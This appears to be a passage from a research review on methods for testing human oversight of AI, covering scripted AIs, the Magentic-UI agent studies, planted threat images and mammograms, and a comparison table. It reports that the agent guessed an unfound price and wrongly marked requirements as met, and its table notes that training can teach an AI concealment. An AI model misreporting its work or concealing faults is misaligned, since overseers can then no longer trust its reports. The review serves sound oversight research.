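Writing errors into the answers is a poor way to study explanations. If researchers had changed "summer" to "fall" by hand in the greyscale experiment, the system's own explanation would still have supported "summer". They would have had to write a new explanation, and they would have learned little from people's reactions to it about the explanations that real systems give. A greyscale system makes its own mistake, so its answer and explanation at least come from the same faulty input.

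### An imaginary AI with a known weakness

A scripted AI gives researchers the most control, because they decide in advance which answers will be right and which wrong, and no real system is involved. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) used one to study how people learn where an AI fails, in *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*.

Their participants played a game in which objects of different shapes, colours and sizes moved along an assembly line, and an AI called Marvin classified each as defective or not. Players could accept Marvin's answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 if it was wrong, or press a "compute" button, which always gave the correct answer but earned nothing. The researchers had assigned the defects at random, so players couldn't learn to spot them and could make money only by learning when to trust Marvin.

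Marvin's mistakes followed a rule that the researchers call an error boundary, such as:

Marvin is wrong if the object is small and a circle

One player's choices show how people discover such a rule. She first learned to overrule Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. She learned to overrule those too, but then made another mistake on a red one. After that, she treated all small circles alike and made the best choice every time. She made most of her mistakes in the first 45 rounds or so.

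With 25 people in each version of the game, the researchers found that some rules were much easier to learn than others:

- Players earned more when Marvin failed on one kind of object ("red and square") than on two ("red and square, or small and circle").
- They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible rules to consider.
- They still improved when Marvin failed on only 85 or 70 per cent of the objects that fitted the rule, as long as it was always right about the rest.
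- They hardly improved when Marvin also failed on 15 per cent of the objects outside the rule. The share of players making the best choice stayed close to half.

The last result matters most for the greyscale design, because a colour-blind system has the same kind of untidy boundary. It sometimes guesses colours correctly and also makes mistakes unrelated to colour. If people can't learn a boundary like that in a game with three features and immediate feedback, they may struggle to diagnose most natural weaknesses.

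The payments offer another explanation, though. Accepting is worthwhile only when Marvin is right more than 80 per cent of the time. When Marvin was always right outside the rule, accepting there earned 4 cents. When it was right 85 per cent of the time, the average was:

0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent

A player who gave up and always pressed the button would have lost about a cent per object, so some players may have been able to work out the rule but had too little reason to try.

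The researchers also discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to exclude people who weren't trying. This probably removed some who tried and failed, so the results may overstate how well people learn.

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), the same team changed Marvin's rule after 75 of the 150 rounds, and Marvin's accuracy rose from 80 to 85 per cent. Players did better if the new version made no new kinds of mistake, for example if it now failed only on small blue squares instead of all blue squares. If it made new kinds of mistake, they did worse than players whose Marvin had never improved. They had evidently learned where the old version failed and were still relying on that outdated knowledge. An overseer who correctly diagnoses a real system's weakness may face the same problem after a software update.

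### An imaginary AI with a known accuracy

Biswas and colleagues had participants use one simulated AI for three tasks, and controlled how often it was wrong rather than where. It was right 30 per cent of the time on grammar, 60 per cent on travel planning and 90 per cent on questions about pictures. Each person did ten items per task and chose whether to answer each one themselves or leave it to the AI. After every item, they saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

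Because the researchers knew exactly what each person had seen, they could calculate how far each estimate should have moved. They first asked what participants would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one. From this they worked out how firmly each person held their starting belief, expressed as a number of imaginary past observations, n₀. Bayes' rule then gives the change after answer number t, where the outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong:

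change in belief = (outcome − current belief) / (n₀ + t)

Suppose someone starts with an estimate of 70 per cent, held as firmly as if it rested on ten observations, and the AI's first answer is wrong. Her estimate should change by (0 − 0.7) / 11, or −0.064, which is a fall of 6.4 percentage points. Participants updated at half that rate, which would lower her estimate by just over three points.

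People were more likely to hand over an item when they thought the AI was accurate, and less likely when they felt confident in their own ability. The AI's actual accuracy on the earlier task made no further difference once the researchers accounted for beliefs carrying over between tasks. People more willing to trust automation also started with higher estimates of the AI's accuracy, by about 8 points for each extra point on a five-point scale of that willingness.

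The errors were random within each task, so participants could learn that the AI was bad at grammar but not what kind of grammar it got wrong. Each accuracy level was also tied to a single task, which makes it hard to separate the effect of poor performance from the effect of grammar. The researchers excluded 35 people for breaking the rules, in some cases by trying to access the stored solutions, which is a particular risk when a script already contains every answer.

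Neither of these studies gave participants explanations, but a scripted AI would work well for testing them. Researchers could write a faithful explanation ("I can't judge small circles reliably"), a plausible but false one, or none, while keeping Marvin's mistakes the same. But the results would apply to explanations that researchers wrote, which real systems may never give.

### Errors that a real system makes by itself

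Scripted games and planted bugs don't closely resemble ordinary work. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), empirical research on oversight has mostly used controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, and has only begun to examine how people oversee AI systems in real settings. Researchers can get closer to real conditions by letting a real system work and studying the mistakes it makes.

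Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, did this with Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and records its steps in a trace of text and screenshots. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, people gave the agent three set tasks and checked the results. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at that task ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated the youth price because it couldn't find it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three got the right answer.

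In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. They identified 39 per cent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 per cent with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65 per cent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The three summaries came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable.

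The third study compared the usual trace with a new display built around requirements and assumptions. Each person judged eight answers that the agent had produced with OpenAI's GPT-5, and half of those answers were wrong.

| | Usual trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

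Each percentage is based on 48 judgements, so the gain in accuracy amounts to two judgements. The published averages also imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the gain came entirely from rejecting fewer right answers. The new display made people faster at finding errors but also more confident when they missed one, possibly because it followed the agent's own account of its work. If the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, participants saw a green tick beside it.

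This resembles the greyscale result, where explanations raised the ratings of failing systems. But the agent's mistakes had many causes, including failing to scroll down a page and guessing a price. With no single weakness to identify, the researchers could not score participants on whether they had found it.

Even deciding whether an answer was wrong took judgement. The aquarium's prices varied from day to day, and the three participants who noticed wanted to use the average, the highest and the weekend price, respectively. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Another participant asked for six tuna recipes, received five and thought that was good enough. People also changed their minds about what they wanted after seeing a partial result.

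The later studies used questions from an existing benchmark, but the researchers had to update some answers because the web had changed. During the second study, they realised that "insufficient information" was a reasonable verdict on several tasks they had meant to mark as either right or wrong. One researcher then decided which tasks those were before analysing the results. These problems don't arise when the researchers' own program colours a cube red.

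### Planted tests in live work

Airports combine planted errors with real work. In threat image projection, software adds an X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag and records a miss if the security officer doesn't spot it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that this gives officers practice and feedback that real threats are too rare to provide. The method also measures their performance. Under an EU regulation, officers at many airports who fall below a minimum detection rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

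Officers at the European airport in the study detected 88 per cent of the fictional threat images. That figure would be misleading if they could tell which images were fake, so the researchers asked 51 of the officers to rate 600 of them. The officers judged that 34 per cent had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun that seemed to pass through a shoe or lay where no terrorist would hide it. The problem was much more common with loose items in a tray (65 per cent) than with bags (8 per cent). Researchers who plant errors in an AI system's output would need a similar check, because an overseer might learn to spot the researchers' style instead of the system's faults.

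Live tests are valuable mainly because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* summarises a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7 per cent of targets when 50 per cent of images contained one, 16 per cent when 10 per cent did, and 30 per cent when 1 per cent did. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage screening, reports that when targets are rare, people also raise fewer false alarms and look at fewer objects before they stop searching.

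Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe looked for the same effect among specialists at work in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3 to 1 per cent. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half had cancer.

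| | Cancers missed | Healthy cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Normal work, about 1% with cancer | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory, 50% with cancer | 12% | 27% |

None of the radiologists reported recognising a planted case during normal work. Seven of the 15 cancers they missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers. The difference in false alarms could be due to chance. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole difference in missed cancers. They doubt that motivation explains it, since radiologists should have tried harder when they believed the patients were real.

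The high detection rates in the greyscale experiment therefore probably overstate how well people would notice failures in a system that seldom fails. Adding more overseers may not solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that combining several people's judgements usually reduced misses, but it did not help in one experiment where 10 per cent of the images contained a target and individuals missed more than half of the targets.

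Planting extra errors to keep people alert also has drawbacks. In a simulation of breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding fake targets led people to find more real ones. But false alarms rose almost threefold, to 20 per cent, and people became no better at telling targets from non-targets. Frequent planted tests can therefore change the behaviour they are meant to measure. Evans and colleagues avoided this by adding very few cases.

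Researchers could test AI oversight in a similar way by turning a small share of a system's incoming pictures grey for several weeks. They would have to stop any resulting error from affecting a real decision. Evans and colleagues gave their planted cases fictitious patient details, kept them out of the official records, and told radiologists the truth only if they tried to file an abnormal report. To test whether overseers can diagnose the fault, though, researchers would need to show it often enough for them to recognise a pattern, which conflicts with keeping it rare.

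### Choosing a method

The table compares these methods with altered inputs and trained-in defects. Planted tests are partly a setting for checking whether people notice errors, and researchers could use several of the other methods to produce those errors.

| Method | What researchers know for certain | Do the errors share one cause? | Do explanations fit the fault? | Realism | Question it suits |
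|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered input, such as greyscale | What information the system did not receive | Mostly, after careful selection of questions | Only if the system can report what it lacks | Good for broken sensors and missing data | Can people name the missing ability? |
| Trained-in defect | How they trained the system; they must measure the result | Usually, but training has side effects | Sometimes; training can also teach concealment | Good for faults that arise in training | Can people or auditors find a hidden tendency? |
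| Errors inserted into output | Which part is wrong and how to correct it | Only if researchers repeat one type of error | No, unless researchers rewrite them | Ordinary-looking work with artificial mistakes | Do people catch an error, and do they know when they haven't? |
| Scripted AI | Every right and wrong answer in advance | They can share a rule, but no real ability is missing | As well as researchers choose to write them | Low | How do people learn where a system fails? |
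| Natural errors | Sometimes only that an answer is wrong, and even that can be disputed | Usually not | Unknown, but they are the ones users would really see | High | How well do people oversee this system today? |
| Planted tests in live work | Which cases they planted and the right response to each | Only if researchers repeat one fault | Depends on how they made the fault | Very high, if nobody recognises the tests | Do overseers still notice when errors are rare? |
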